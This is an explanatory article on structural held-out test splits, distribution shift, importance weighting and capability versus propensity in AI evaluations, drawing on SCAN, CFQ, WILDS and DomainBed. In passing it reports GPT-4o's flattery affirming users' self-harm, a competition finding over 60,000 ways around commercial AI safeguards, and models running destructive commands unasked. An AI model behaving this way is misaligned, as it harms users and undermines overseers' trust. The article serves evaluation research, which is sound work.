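# Structural held-out tests and the transfer of AI capability evaluations to deployment

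## Why a test score and later performance can differ

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer writes. Before anyone relies on the model, its developer tests it on examples it did not learn from and uses the score to predict how well it will perform in use. That prediction can be close or badly wrong. Part of the gap between the score and later performance has an exact statistical explanation, and the rest depends on how the test relates to the work people want the model to do.

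### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually divide their examples into training, validation and test data. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the training data. The developer then uses the validation data to choose between versions of the model, such as a larger and a smaller one. The test data are kept out of both steps and ideally used only once. If the developer keeps adjusting the model to raise its test score, the test data are serving as validation data, and the score overstates how well the model performs on new examples.

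In a random split, chance decides which examples go into the training part and which into the test part. Both parts therefore follow the same distribution, meaning that each kind of example has the same probability of turning up in either, and the test data are called in-distribution (ID). In a structural split, the developer picks a property (a combination, length, template, source or date) and arranges for it to occur in the test part but not in the training part. These test data are out-of-distribution (OOD) because they come from a different distribution than the training data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) expresses a structural split as a rule in which a yes-or-no test on some property τ of each example determines which part the example goes into. For a collection of translated sentences, τ might be length, with short sentences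 used for training and long ones for testing.

Random splits were the norm in language processing for decades, and scores on them rose fast. On GLUE, a popular set of language-understanding tasks, scores rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to over 90 within a year. Hupkes and colleagues recount that, over roughly the same period, many studies found models that had top scores on random splits but failed on longer sequences, other genres of text or new combinations of familiar words.

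The ID/OOD distinction is harder to apply to large language models because their training text is enormous and often secret. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for cases where researchers presume, without checking, that the test differs from the training data. Sometimes they have no way to check. An outsider who writes a new exam for such a model can describe how the questions were made, but cannot be sure that the training data contained nothing like them.

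### What can shift

If x is an input and y is the right answer to it, the distribution of examples is p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x). Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) is how probable each answer is given that input. Either factor can change.

Covariate shift occurs when only p(x), the distribution of inputs, changes. This is roughly what happens when a translation system that learned from edited prose has to handle forum posts. The inputs look different, but the standard for a correct translation stays the same. A change in the mix of groups is a special case, in which every kind of input was already present but in different proportions. Average accuracy can hide a group on which the model does badly. Hupkes and colleagues describe classifiers that gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score because the word "gay" appeared so often in toxic comments. One remedy is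 to report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

The relation between input and answer, p(y|x), can also change. For example, "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. Hupkes and colleagues call this label shift, and others call it concept shift. Some authors instead use "label shift" for a change in how often each answer occurs, which Kimura and Hino (2024) call target shift in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*.

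### Three inferences

A reader who concludes from a 90% test score that the model will be right nine times out of ten in use is making three inferences.

One step in predicting later performance from a test score is to infer from the test sample to the distribution it came from. A model's expected error is its average loss over the whole distribution, where the loss is a penalty for each answer (in the simplest case, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one). Nobody can compute this directly, so testers average the loss over the n examples they have. Each example is drawn independently from the distribution, so its expected loss equals the model's expected error, and so does the expected value of the average. The test error is therefore an unbiased estimate, but only if the developer fixed the model before looking at the test. The estimate still has sampling error. With 1,000 questions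 and a score of 90%, the 95% interval runs from about 88% to 92%.

Evaluators often don't state that they are inferring from a test's questions to similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider intervals because a different sample of questions could have produced a different score. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on a set of hard science questions but not in generalized accuracy.

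Another inference is from performance on that distribution to performance on the task as intended. A dataset samples a task in one particular way, and the way it is collected leaves patterns that are not part of the task. In natural language inference, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Hupkes and colleagues report that models learned to answer correctly from the second sentence alone, because the people who wrote the examples had tended to use negations for contradictions. A feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the task as intended is called a shortcut. A random split puts the same shortcut in the test set, which inflates the score, and a larger test of the same kind only measures the inflated score more precisely. To find the problem, somebody has to state what the task is and then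 test on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

The last inference is from performance on the task to performance in deployment. A model may do the intended task well and still perform poorly or behave in worrying ways in deployment, because users bring other requests, connect it to other software or talk to it for hours. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, cite a case from April 2025, when OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed excessive flattery in its model GPT-4o. In use, the model affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also notes that a system assessed under restricted access may present different risks once someone connects it to more powerful tools.

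A random split supports only an inference from the sample to the distribution it came from. A structural split can add evidence about the task, but only for the property that the developer held out. For example, good performance on longer sentences does not show that a model can handle text from a new source. A structural split is relevant to deployment only to the extent that deployment data differ from the training data in the same way as the test data. Determining whether they do requires information about deployment that the split does not provide.

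### Reweighting a score for a new mix

Where deployment differs from the test only in proportions, simple arithmetic can correct the score. The method is importance weighting. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) describes it as principled and widely adopted, and traces it to work by Shimodaira in 2000. Let p be the distribution of the test, q that of deployment, and L(x, y) the model's loss on an example. The expected error in deployment is a sum over all possible examples, each weighted by its probability there:

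R(q) = Σ q(x, y) · L(x, y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x, y) changes nothing, provided p(x, y) is not zero:

R(q) = Σ p(x, y) · [q(x, y) / p(x, y)] · L(x, y)

The right-hand side is an average over the test distribution, so the test sample can estimate it. The tester multiplies the loss on each test item by its weight w = q/p and averages the results. Examples that are more common in deployment than in the test have weights above 1, and rarer ones have weights below 1. Under covariate shift, p(y|x) cancels and the weight simplifies to q(x)/p(x), so unlabelled deployment inputs are enough to estimate it. If p(y|x) may also have changed, the tester needs labelled deployment examples, and with enough of those can measure the deployment error directly.

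Suppose a model answers 90% of type A questions correctly and 40% of type B. The test contains 95% type A and 5% type B, so the score is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.875, or 87.5%. In deployment, the two types are equally common. Reweighting the test to match gives each type A item a weight of 0.50/0.95, about 0.53, and each type B item a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10. The corrected accuracy is 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.65, or 65%. The 22.5-point drop comes entirely from the different mix of questions, not from a change in the model or a fault in the test.

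The correction makes the estimate less precise. If the test had 1,000 items, only 50 were of type B, and those 50 now determine half of the result. The standard error rises from about 1 percentage point to about 3.5. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) describes the same problem in training, where a few examples, or even one, can receive weights large enough to dominate the outcome. The weights are also estimates, and Kimura and Hino note that they become much less accurate when the two distributions are far apart, which is when the correction matters most. The correction also assumes that "type A" means the same thing in the test and in deployment. If type A questions are harder in deployment, the 90% figure is wrong for deployment even before weighting.

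If deployment also includes questions of a type C that the test never contained, then p = 0 for those questions, the ratio q/p is undefined, and there are no test items to weight. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves two results for training data reweighted towards a new distribution, and the same algebra applies to a test reweighted towards deployment. If the sample's distribution covers everything that can occur in the target, the weighted error equals the true error. If it does not, and every answer carries some positive loss, the weighted error is always lower than the true error, because the missing region contributes nothing to the sum.

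Suppose deployment is 40% type A, 40% type B and 20% type C, and the model is 90% accurate on A and 40% accurate on B. Types A and B contribute 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 to overall accuracy. Type C can contribute anything from 0 to 0.20, so the true figure lies between 52% and 72%. A tester who subtracts the weighted error on A and B, 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.28, from 1 will report 72%, which is the best possible case because it counts every type C item as correct. A tester who rescales the weights to average 1 will report 65%, which assumes that type C is as hard as an even mixture of A and B. Collecting more A and B items does not narrow the range. That requires type C items, or an argument from outside the data about how type C resembles the others.

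It can be hard to notice that a type C exists. Fang and colleagues point out that the usual two-sample statistical tests can detect that the distributions differ, but are poor at distinguishing a change in the mix of cases from a region that one sample lacks entirely.

### Capability and propensity

For a powerful general-purpose model, it matters whether the model will take a given action at all, as well as how often it gives the right answer. Capability is what a model can do when it is well prompted, equipped and motivated. Propensity is how often it does something in given circumstances. Most strong coding models can write a command that deletes a database, but the database's owner wants to know how often a model will run one unasked.

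In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) model this distinction mathematically. For a capability, the probability of success on a task always rises with ability. For a propensity, they use a hill-shaped curve, because too much or too little can do harm. In their example, the choices are $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A reckless system chooses the $500 gamble and an overcautious one chooses the certain $10, though both can do the arithmetic. Across six families of language models, capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either alone.

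Test scores and later performance can also differ on safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if they had access to dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safe conduct under pressure, so a developer cannot infer one from the other.

Release decisions need evidence about both capability and propensity. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that highly consequential release decisions by companies and governments partly rely on model evaluations, including tests for harmful capabilities. Capability limits how severe a harm could be, and propensity partly affects how likely it is. Where the danger is misuse, the user supplies the intent and can get around the model's tendency to refuse. Casper and colleagues mention a competition that found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19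 commercial systems. A developer would therefore be unwise to release a model with a dangerous skill merely because it declined to use that skill in testing. Where the danger is that the model acts harmfully on its own, judging it by capability alone would rule out nearly every useful system.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as access to tools) as separate sources of risk. In practice, though, capabilities are tested more than propensities. For example, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model for programming, gives results from several biology tests but only one assessment of propensity, which concerns honesty.

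Capabilities and propensities also call for different evidence. One reproducible success is enough to show that a model can do something, but a failure may mean only that the testers did not elicit the ability. A propensity is a rate over some mix of circumstances, and everything about types A, B and C applies to it. Propensities are even harder to measure when the behaviour is rare. If a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 conversations from exactly the right mix will miss it about 99 times in 100, but a service with a million conversations a day will produce about ten cases daily.

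## Choosing what to hold out

To make a structural split, a developer must choose which property to keep out of the training data, and the choice depends on what they want to claim. To claim that a tumour detector will work at new hospitals, they need to test it on images from a hospital that supplied no training data. To claim that a translation model has learned what "twice" means, they need to test it on sentences that pair "twice" with verbs it never accompanied in training. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on evaluating language systems and likewise concludes that the purpose of the evaluation should decide the split, and that no split is right for every purpose.

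Hupkes and colleagues list four purposes of generalization tests: finding out where a model is usable, comparing it with human learners, checking that it learned the intended task, and checking that it works fairly for different groups. A failure can matter for one purpose and not for another. If a model fails on sentences that customers will never type, that is evidence that it hasn't learned the language, but little evidence that it will serve those customers badly.

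The main choices are these:

| The test part contains | Success supports the claim that the model | Failure may mean that |
|---|---|---|
| New combinations of known parts | can recombine those parts in those ways | it learned whole phrases, or saw too little of one part |
| Longer or deeper problems | has a method that works up to the longest length in the test | the method breaks down, or the model stops too early |
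| Unseen templates | does not need to have met the sentence or query pattern before | it memorised patterns and filled in the blanks |
| A new source or site | can cope with that site's equipment, customs and population | it relied on quirks of the old sites |
| A later date | can cope with the changes of that period | the world changed, or the answers depend on newer facts |
| A new group of users | works for people who supplied no training data | it relied on the habits of the original users |

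In every row, a model might also fail because the held-out examples are simply harder. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) give the example of wheat in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, so a program that counts wheat heads might do badly in a dense region even after training on local photographs. When they have enough data, Koh and colleagues therefore train a second model partly on examples of the held-out kind and give both models the same test. The difference between the two scores is a fairer measure of the harm done by the shift.

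### SCAN

The founding case for structural splits is SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in an artificial language of 13 words. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) gave each command exactly one correct translation into a sequence built from six actions. "Jump" becomes JUMP, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP repeated four times. "Jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. Anyone who knows the rules can translate a command they have never seen.

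Lake and Baroni trained recurrent neural networks, which read the command word by word and then output the actions one at a time. They tried 180 configurations, ran each five times on every split, and reported both the best configuration overall and the best one for each split.

| Split | Training part | Test part | Best network overall | Best network for this split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of commands | The other 20% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
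| Length | 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions | 3,920 commands that need 24 to 48 | 13.8% | 20.8% |
| New verb: "turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | "Turn left" inside longer commands | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| New verb: "jump" | "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | "Jump" inside longer commands | 0.08% | 1.2% |

The random split was easy. After training on only 4% of the commands, the best overall network translated about 93% of the rest correctly. On the length split, nearly all its successes were among the shortest test sequences. Some of the errors came from stopping at the wrong point. When the experimenters forced the networks to produce the right number of actions, the accuracy of the best network for that split rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

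A split that holds out a word from the training inputs can still leave its meaning in the training outputs, as the difference between "turn left" and "jump" shows. Both verbs appeared in training only as bare commands. But the action LTURN also occurs in the translation of "walk left" and many other commands, so the networks were trained to produce it in many contexts. JUMP occurred only in the translation of "jump". Even the 90% score on "turn left" did not mean that the network had learned a rule. In the run that Lake and Baroni examined, it could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

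The "jump" test was arguably fair, because the training data showed every modifier applied to other verbs and so contained the evidence for the rules. But Lake and Baroni conceded that a network might have no reason to think jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. They therefore added some longer "jump" commands to the training data and retrained the network that had done best on this split. With eight such commands it got 38.3% of the rest right, with 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The network could generalise, but it needed many more examples than a learner with a rule for "twice" would.

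Other researchers soon questioned how much SCAN could show. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reversed the task, so that models had to recover the command from the actions, and found that models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed task. Scores also depend on how the data is split. According to *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), one method of generating extra training examples scored 82% on the "jump" split and on a split that held out "around right", but under 52% on splits that maximised compound divergence, a measure of how differently the training and test sets combine the same pieces.

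Large language models later solved the length split when shown how to break commands into parts. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) tested code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*. It scored 16.7% when the prompt contained only commands and their translations, and 16.2% when the prompt also explained each translation. In their method, they first showed the model eight examples of how to break a long command into short ones. The model then translated the pieces from shortest to longest, with 14 worked translations and its earlier answers in the prompt. Accuracy rose to 99.7%, with 13 errors in the whole test set, and was about the same on the other splits.

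An evaluator who had tried only the two ordinary prompts would have concluded that the model lacked the capability. But the task on which it scored 99.7% was easier than the original one. Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 translations to cover the meaning of the whole language, and the model could write "LOOK" * 2 and leave a script to expand it. Their experiment shows that the model could apply demonstrated rules to longer commands, whereas Lake and Baroni had asked whether a network would work out the rules from ordinary examples.

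Small models that learn from SCAN alone still do badly on its held-out tests. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports a score of zero on the "jump" split for two-layer transformers, which are small versions of the networks behind current language models. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that transformers trained on SCAN failed on longer commands and new templates, whereas a specialised model trained on randomly generated grammars scored 99.59% on the full task. The failure therefore depends on the network's design and training, and is not a limit on neural networks in general.

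### Five ways to split one programming task

"New combinations" covers several different things, and a programming task called DeepCoder makes it possible to separate them. The model sees a few inputs and outputs and must write a short program that turns one into the other. For example, a program that squares every number and then sorts the results turns [5, 3, −4] into [9, 16, 25]. Shi, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *ExeDec*, devised five structural splits, and *Shedding Light in Task Decomposition in Program Synthesis* (2025) gives exact definitions for a version of them:

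- **Length.** Training programs have one to four lines and test programs have five.
- **Different concepts together.** The operations form two groups. Each training program stays within one group, and test programs mix the two. A practical counterpart is a model that has seen code using either of two libraries and must now use both at once.
- **Concepts in a new order.** In training, operations from the first group come first and those from the second come later. The test reverses the order. A programmer does something similar when a function that used to check inputs has to check final results.
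- **A new operation in context.** An operation called Scanl1, which combines the items of a list cumulatively (as in a running total), occurs in training only as a one-line program. In the test it is part of longer programs. This is the "jump" test again.
- **New functionality.** In training, Scanl1 works only with subtraction and minimum. In the test it must work with addition, multiplication and maximum, which the model could infer from how other operations use them. A library update that adds an option to a familiar function poses the same problem.

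Shi and colleagues tried these splits on Google's PaLM 2, with shorter programs and four solved examples in each prompt. The model solved 23 of 200 problems when the examples and the problem came from the same distribution. On the five splits, in the order above, it solved 0, 1, 6, 0 and 5. Since it solved so few problems even without a shift, the small differences between the splits mean little. Tests of this kind need a model that does well in distribution, because otherwise its score has little room to fall.

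Stronger methods do differ in which splits they handle best. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) compared two neural methods on DeepCoder. One was better with longer programs and new mixtures of concepts, and the other with new orders and new functionality. Averaging the five scores would hide this difference. In the same paper, methods also failed on problems that were no bigger than the ones they had learned. Several learned perfectly to shift a list by seven, eight or nine places, then scored zero on shifts of one, two or three.

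Template splits serve a similar purpose for questions that people actually ask. GeoQuery pairs questions about geography with database queries. "What is the capital of Texas?" and "What is the capital of Ohio?" need the same query with a different state name. If a random split puts the first in training and the second in the test, a model can answer the second by swapping the name. A template split keeps all questions with the same query pattern on one side. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) uses both a template split and a length split of GeoQuery, which are different tests built from the same questions.

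### Sites, dates and users

SCAN tests a known rule, which makes failures easier to diagnose than those at a held-out hospital. Hospitals differ from one another in dozens of ways at once, and nobody has a full list. But holding out a whole site tests the model on a shift that really occurs.

WILDS consists of such shifts. In its tumour-detection dataset, models were trained on tissue images from some hospitals and tested on images from another. Accuracy was 93.2% on new images from the training hospitals and 70.3% on images from the unseen hospital. The split alone cannot show why accuracy fell, but Koh and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that differences in how laboratories stain tissue are the main source of variation in similar datasets.

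Other WILDS datasets hold out dates or people. One uses satellite images from before 2013 for training and images from 2016 onwards for testing. A model's score is its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst, and some regions, such as Africa, have far fewer images than others. Another dataset consists of product reviews and tests models on reviewers who weren't in the training data. The score is the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers, so a model has to work for nearly all of them to score well.

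A large number of images can give false confidence with splits of this kind. The tumour dataset has 455,954 images but only five hospitals. A large test set measures performance at the held-out hospital very precisely but gives only one observation of how performance varies between hospitals. Similarly, a test on later data covers only one period, during which conditions might have changed unusually little.

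Leave-one-domain-out testing gets more out of a small number of sources. A domain here is one source or style of data, such as a hospital or a set of cartoons. The developer trains on all the domains but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until every domain has been left out once. If each domain is a separate dataset, this is called leave-one-dataset-out testing. The individual scores are worth reporting alongside the average, because a spread from 60% to 95% suggests that performance at a new site could be well below the average.

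Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a testing suite called DomainBed that applies this procedure to seven image datasets. They compared ordinary training with eight algorithms designed to perform better on new domains. Under the same conditions, none beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average.

### Choosing the final model is part of the method

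Developers use validation data to choose the final model. In a random split, these data resemble the test data. In a structural split, they might resemble the training data, the test data or neither, and the choice of validation data can change the test result completely.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing:

- Validate on spare examples from the training domains. This assumes that the test domain resembles them.
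- Hold out each training domain in turn, keep the settings that give the best average on the held-out domains, and retrain on all of them. This assumes that the test domain is one more draw from the same pool of domains.
- Validate on examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not accept it as a valid benchmark method, because the developer would not have such examples.

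One dataset in DomainBed, Colored MNIST, contains coloured handwritten digits, and the link between colour and answer changes from one domain to the next. Invariant risk minimization, an algorithm designed to ignore such unstable links, scored 51.8% with the first way of choosing a version of the model, 36.3% with the second and 70.2% with the third. The algorithm and the data were the same each time. A paper that reported only the 70.2% would make the algorithm look successful, although the algorithm's users would have no legitimate way to find that version of the model.

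Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm is incomplete until its designers say how to choose the final model. A reported score is also incomplete without this information. In WILDS, Koh and colleagues compromise by validating on different data with a shift similar to the one in the test. For wildlife photographs, the training, validation and test sets each come from different cameras.

### How distant should the test be?

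One way to choose what to hold out is to make the test as different as possible from the training data while keeping it within the task. If a shortcut works only on data like the training data, it is less likely to work the more the test differs from them.

Some made-up numbers show how far this argument goes. Suppose one model has learned the task and another has learned a shortcut, and a tester wants to know which of the two they have. Their chances of passing three tests are as follows:

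| Test | Model that learned the task | Model that learned a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 95% | 90% |
| Distant | 70% | 5% |
| Extreme | 10% | 1% |

Passing the near test is almost no evidence that a model has learned the task, because both models usually pass. On the distant test, the model that learned the task is 14 times as likely to pass, and the other model is about three times as likely to fail, so either result is informative. Passing the extreme test would also be strong evidence, but it will seldom happen, and failing it is almost no evidence because both models nearly always fail. Making a test more distant helps only as long as a model that has learned the task would still have a good chance of passing.

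The DomainBed paper questions its own datasets, asking why anyone should expect a network trained only on photographs to recognise cartoons. It observes that a person who wanted to classify cartoons would just collect and label some. Koh and colleagues required the shifts in WILDS to be solvable in principle, because no model can cope with arbitrary change.

The main reason to copy the expected deployment shift is that robustness to one kind of shift need not carry over to another. Some image models tolerate artificial blur and noise but do badly on a new dataset, and one method that improved results on a standard set of images consistently worsened them on satellite images. Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, found that two kinds of model scored within 5% of each other on longer texts but at least 10% apart on new combinations. A developer who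 picks the most exotic test available may therefore measure robustness to a change that will never happen in deployment.

WILDS is built from real shifts, but Koh and colleagues included only those that caused a large drop in performance. They list others that did not, including shifts to restaurant reviews by new users and at later dates. WILDS therefore shows that real shifts can hurt performance, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

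The two approaches suit different claims, so a developer who wants to make both claims needs both tests. The distant test is better for showing that a model has learned a task, provided the training data contain enough evidence for the model to pass. A test at another hospital may look unambitious, but it is better for showing that a product will work at the next hospital.

### An example: a code-reading model trained on Python

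Suppose a developer has trained a model, from scratch and only on Python, to describe what a program will do when it runs. If the product is for Python programmers, failures on Java are irrelevant. The developer should hold out whole code repositories, preferably later ones, because a random split of files would put parts of the same project in both the training and test sets. WILDS includes a related test in which a model predicts the next class or method name in Python code. Its accuracy was 75.4% on repositories represented in its training data and 67.9% on new ones.

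Now suppose the developer wants to claim that the model can read programs in general. Java then belongs to the task, and a Java test is a reasonable choice. It needs some care:

1. **Match the programs.** The developer writes the same 500 programs in both languages. If the model describes 90% of the Python versions correctly and 60% of the Java versions, harder programs cannot explain the gap.
2. **Remove what Python could not have taught.** In Python, 7 / 2 is 3.5. In Java, the same expression gives 3. A model that gets this wrong has read the code sensibly and lacks a fact about Java. The developer can leave such cases out or put a short description of Java in the prompt, much as Shi and colleagues described their programming language to PaLM 2.
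3. **Look for shortcuts that survive the change.** A function called `sortByDate` gives away its purpose in any language. A model that reads the names and ignores the code would pass in Java as well. Replacing the names with meaningless ones is a smaller change than switching languages, but it is the better test for this shortcut.
4. **Choose the final model without Java.** Spare Python files would favour the version that is best at Python. Programs in a third language, such as C++, are closer to the purpose, if the developer is willing to assume that coping with C++ is a guide to coping with Java.

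This plan works only because the developer controls the training data. A general-purpose language model was almost certainly trained on large amounts of Java, so Java is not held out for such a model. Shi and colleagues faced this problem with PaLM 2, so they wrote the test programs with an invented library that could not have been in the model's training data.

A high score on the Java test would be good evidence that the model's skill extends beyond Python, at least to a language that shares many of Python's basic ideas. Lisp, which looks quite different, would be a harder test. Neither test would show whether the model can follow a Python program ten times longer than any it was trained on. The developer needs a length split for that.

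## Building the split and measuring the difference

A developer who wants to test a model on new combinations of known parts can easily hold out too little. Even if none of the test's sentence patterns occur in training, most of the phrases inside those sentences may, in which case a model that has memorised phrases will pass. The developer can also hold out so much that some words hardly occur in training, and then the test measures vocabulary. Researchers have therefore developed measures of how differently two datasets combine the same parts, and procedures for finding a split with the desired difference.

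### Atoms, compounds and divergence

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, call the basic parts of an example its atoms and the ways they combine its compounds. In "Who directed Inception?", the atoms include the verb, the film and the pattern "Who [verb] [film]?", while "Who directed [film]?" is a compound. They want a split in which each atom is about as frequent in the test part as in the training part, but the frequencies of compounds differ as much as possible between the two. If a model fails the test, unfamiliar words are unlikely to be the reason.

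To turn these conditions into numbers, let p be the share of a given atom or compound in the training part and q its share in the test part. The Chernoff coefficient is a sum over all atoms, or over all compounds:

C = Σ p^α · q^(1−α)

The divergence is 1 − C, where C is 1 when the two sets of shares are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. For atoms, Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5, which treats the two sets alike. For compounds, they set it to 0.1 because whether a compound occurs in training at all matters more than how often it occurs.

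Suppose a dataset pairs four verbs with four objects. That makes 16 pairs, each with 100 examples, and the developer holds out the diagonal:

| | car | door | table | boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **wash** | test | train | train | train |
| **paint** | train | test | train | train |
| **lift** | train | train | test | train |
| **sell** | train | train | train | test |

The training part has 1,200 examples covering 12 pairs, and the test part has 400 examples covering the other four. Each of the eight words makes up one-eighth of the words in each part, so the coefficient for atoms is 8 × (1/8)^0.5 × (1/8)^0.5 = 1 and the atom divergence is 0. No pair occurs in both parts, so every term in the sum for pairs is 0, which makes the coefficient 0 and the pair divergence 1.

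A random split of the same size puts about 75 examples of each pair in training and 25 in the test. Each pair then makes up about 1/16 of both sets, so both divergences are close to 0 (chance differences leave a pair divergence of around 0.002). A model could pass this test by memorising all 16 pairs.

Pair divergence is not enough by itself. If the developer holds out the whole "wash" row instead of the diagonal, the pair divergence is again 1, but the atom divergence rises to 0.5 because "wash" never occurs in training. The choice of α also matters. If the developer moves one example of each diagonal pair into the training part, the pair divergence drops from 1 to 0.43. With α at 0.5, it would still be 0.94, even though every pair in the test now also occurs in training.

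### The CFQ dataset

To apply this method to questions, a developer has to know the atoms of every question. Keysers and colleagues therefore generated their own questions, using a program that built them from a set of 443 rules and recorded which ones it used for each question. The rules are the atoms, and groups of connected rules are the compounds. The resulting dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), contains 239,357 questions, many of them about films. Each comes with a query that retrieves the answer from Freebase, a database of facts, and the model's task is to write that query.

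Small compounds occur inside larger ones, so weighting all compounds equally would count the same novelty many times. Keysers and colleagues give a compound less weight the more reliably it occurs inside one particular larger compound. A compound that occurs only inside that larger one has a weight of 0.

They then search for a split as follows:

1. Start with an empty training part and an empty test part.
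2. Add examples to one part or the other, keeping the two sizes in proportion. Each time, choose the example that keeps both divergences closest to their targets.
3. Now and then, remove an example, so that a poor early choice does not spoil the whole split.
4. Repeat from a different random first example to get further splits.

To build a maximum compound divergence (MCD) split, the search looks for the highest compound divergence it can reach with an atom divergence of no more than 0.02. Each CFQ split has about 96,000 training questions and 12,000 test questions. This leaves about half the dataset unused, so the search has more questions to select from.

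| Split of CFQ | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unseen query patterns | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Longer queries | 0.033 | 0.176 |
| Three MCD splits | 0.020 | 0.694 to 0.713 |

By this measure, holding out query patterns is almost the same as splitting at random, because the held-out patterns are new as wholes but made of pieces that also appear in the training data.

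Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network from scratch. The networks wrote 97.4% to 98.5% of the queries correctly on the random split, but averaged 14.9% to 18.9% on the MCD splits. On SCAN, the artificial command language, the same procedure lowered their accuracy from nearly 100% to between 1.1% and 6.1%. The researchers also built splits with intermediate divergences, and accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between CFQ splits, while differences in length explained 11% to 22%. According to *-CFQ* (2020), the relation also held for networks designed to recombine familiar parts.

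One question that every network got wrong was "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for films. The training set had 1,432 questions with two verbs and one film ("Did [someone] [verb] and [verb] [film]?") and 909 with one verb and two films, but none with two verbs and two films. Keysers and colleagues examined a query that a network produced for this question. It checked whether the director had edited M0 and directed both films, but not whether he had edited M1.

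More data of the same kind did not look like a solution, because the gains had largely levelled off by about 80,000 training questions. On a random split, a tenth of the data was enough for over 95% accuracy.

Two splits with the same divergence can still differ in difficulty. The networks scored between 29% and 37% on the first MCD split, but their average over all three splits was under 19%, so they must have scored around 10% on the other two. A developer should therefore build several splits and report the score on each. Keysers and colleagues also advise adjusting a model's settings on a random split, because validation data with the same divergence as the test set would leak information about the test set.

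Other researchers have applied the method to data that was not generated from a grammar. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) uses a video dataset whose labels combine 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes, a larger version of the verb and object example. Its split has an atom divergence below 0.02 and a compound divergence above 0.6. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) applies the method to questions written by people. It takes the atoms and compounds from each question's formal-language query and ignores the question's wording. Its search requires only that every atom occur at least once in training, and then swaps examples between the training and test sets as long as a swap raises the compound divergence.

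### Unobserved local structures

Compound divergence describes a whole test set and does not identify which questions are hard. In *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022) tried to predict success on individual questions. They trained four language models on many splits of five datasets that require turning a question into a small program. All four models succeeded or failed together on 75% to 87% of the test questions, far more often than expected by chance. Difficulty therefore depends mostly on the question and the training data rather than on the model.

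Bogin and colleagues trace a test program's difficulty to small pieces of the program. A program is a tree of symbols, so in or(exists(dog), …), for instance, "exists" sits directly below "or". A local structure is a connected group of two to four symbols, such as a parent and its child or two neighbours under one parent. They predict that a program will be hard if it contains a local structure that never occurs in training, unless training contains a similar one. Two structures are similar if they have the same shape and differ in one symbol, and the two differing symbols tend to have the same neighbours. For each structure in a test program, the tester finds the closest structure in training and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. The lowest of these scores is the program's predicted easiness.

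When the models failed on programs with "exists" below "or", the mistake often came exactly where "exists" belonged. In one case, all four models wrote the program correctly up to that point, and then each made a different mistake.

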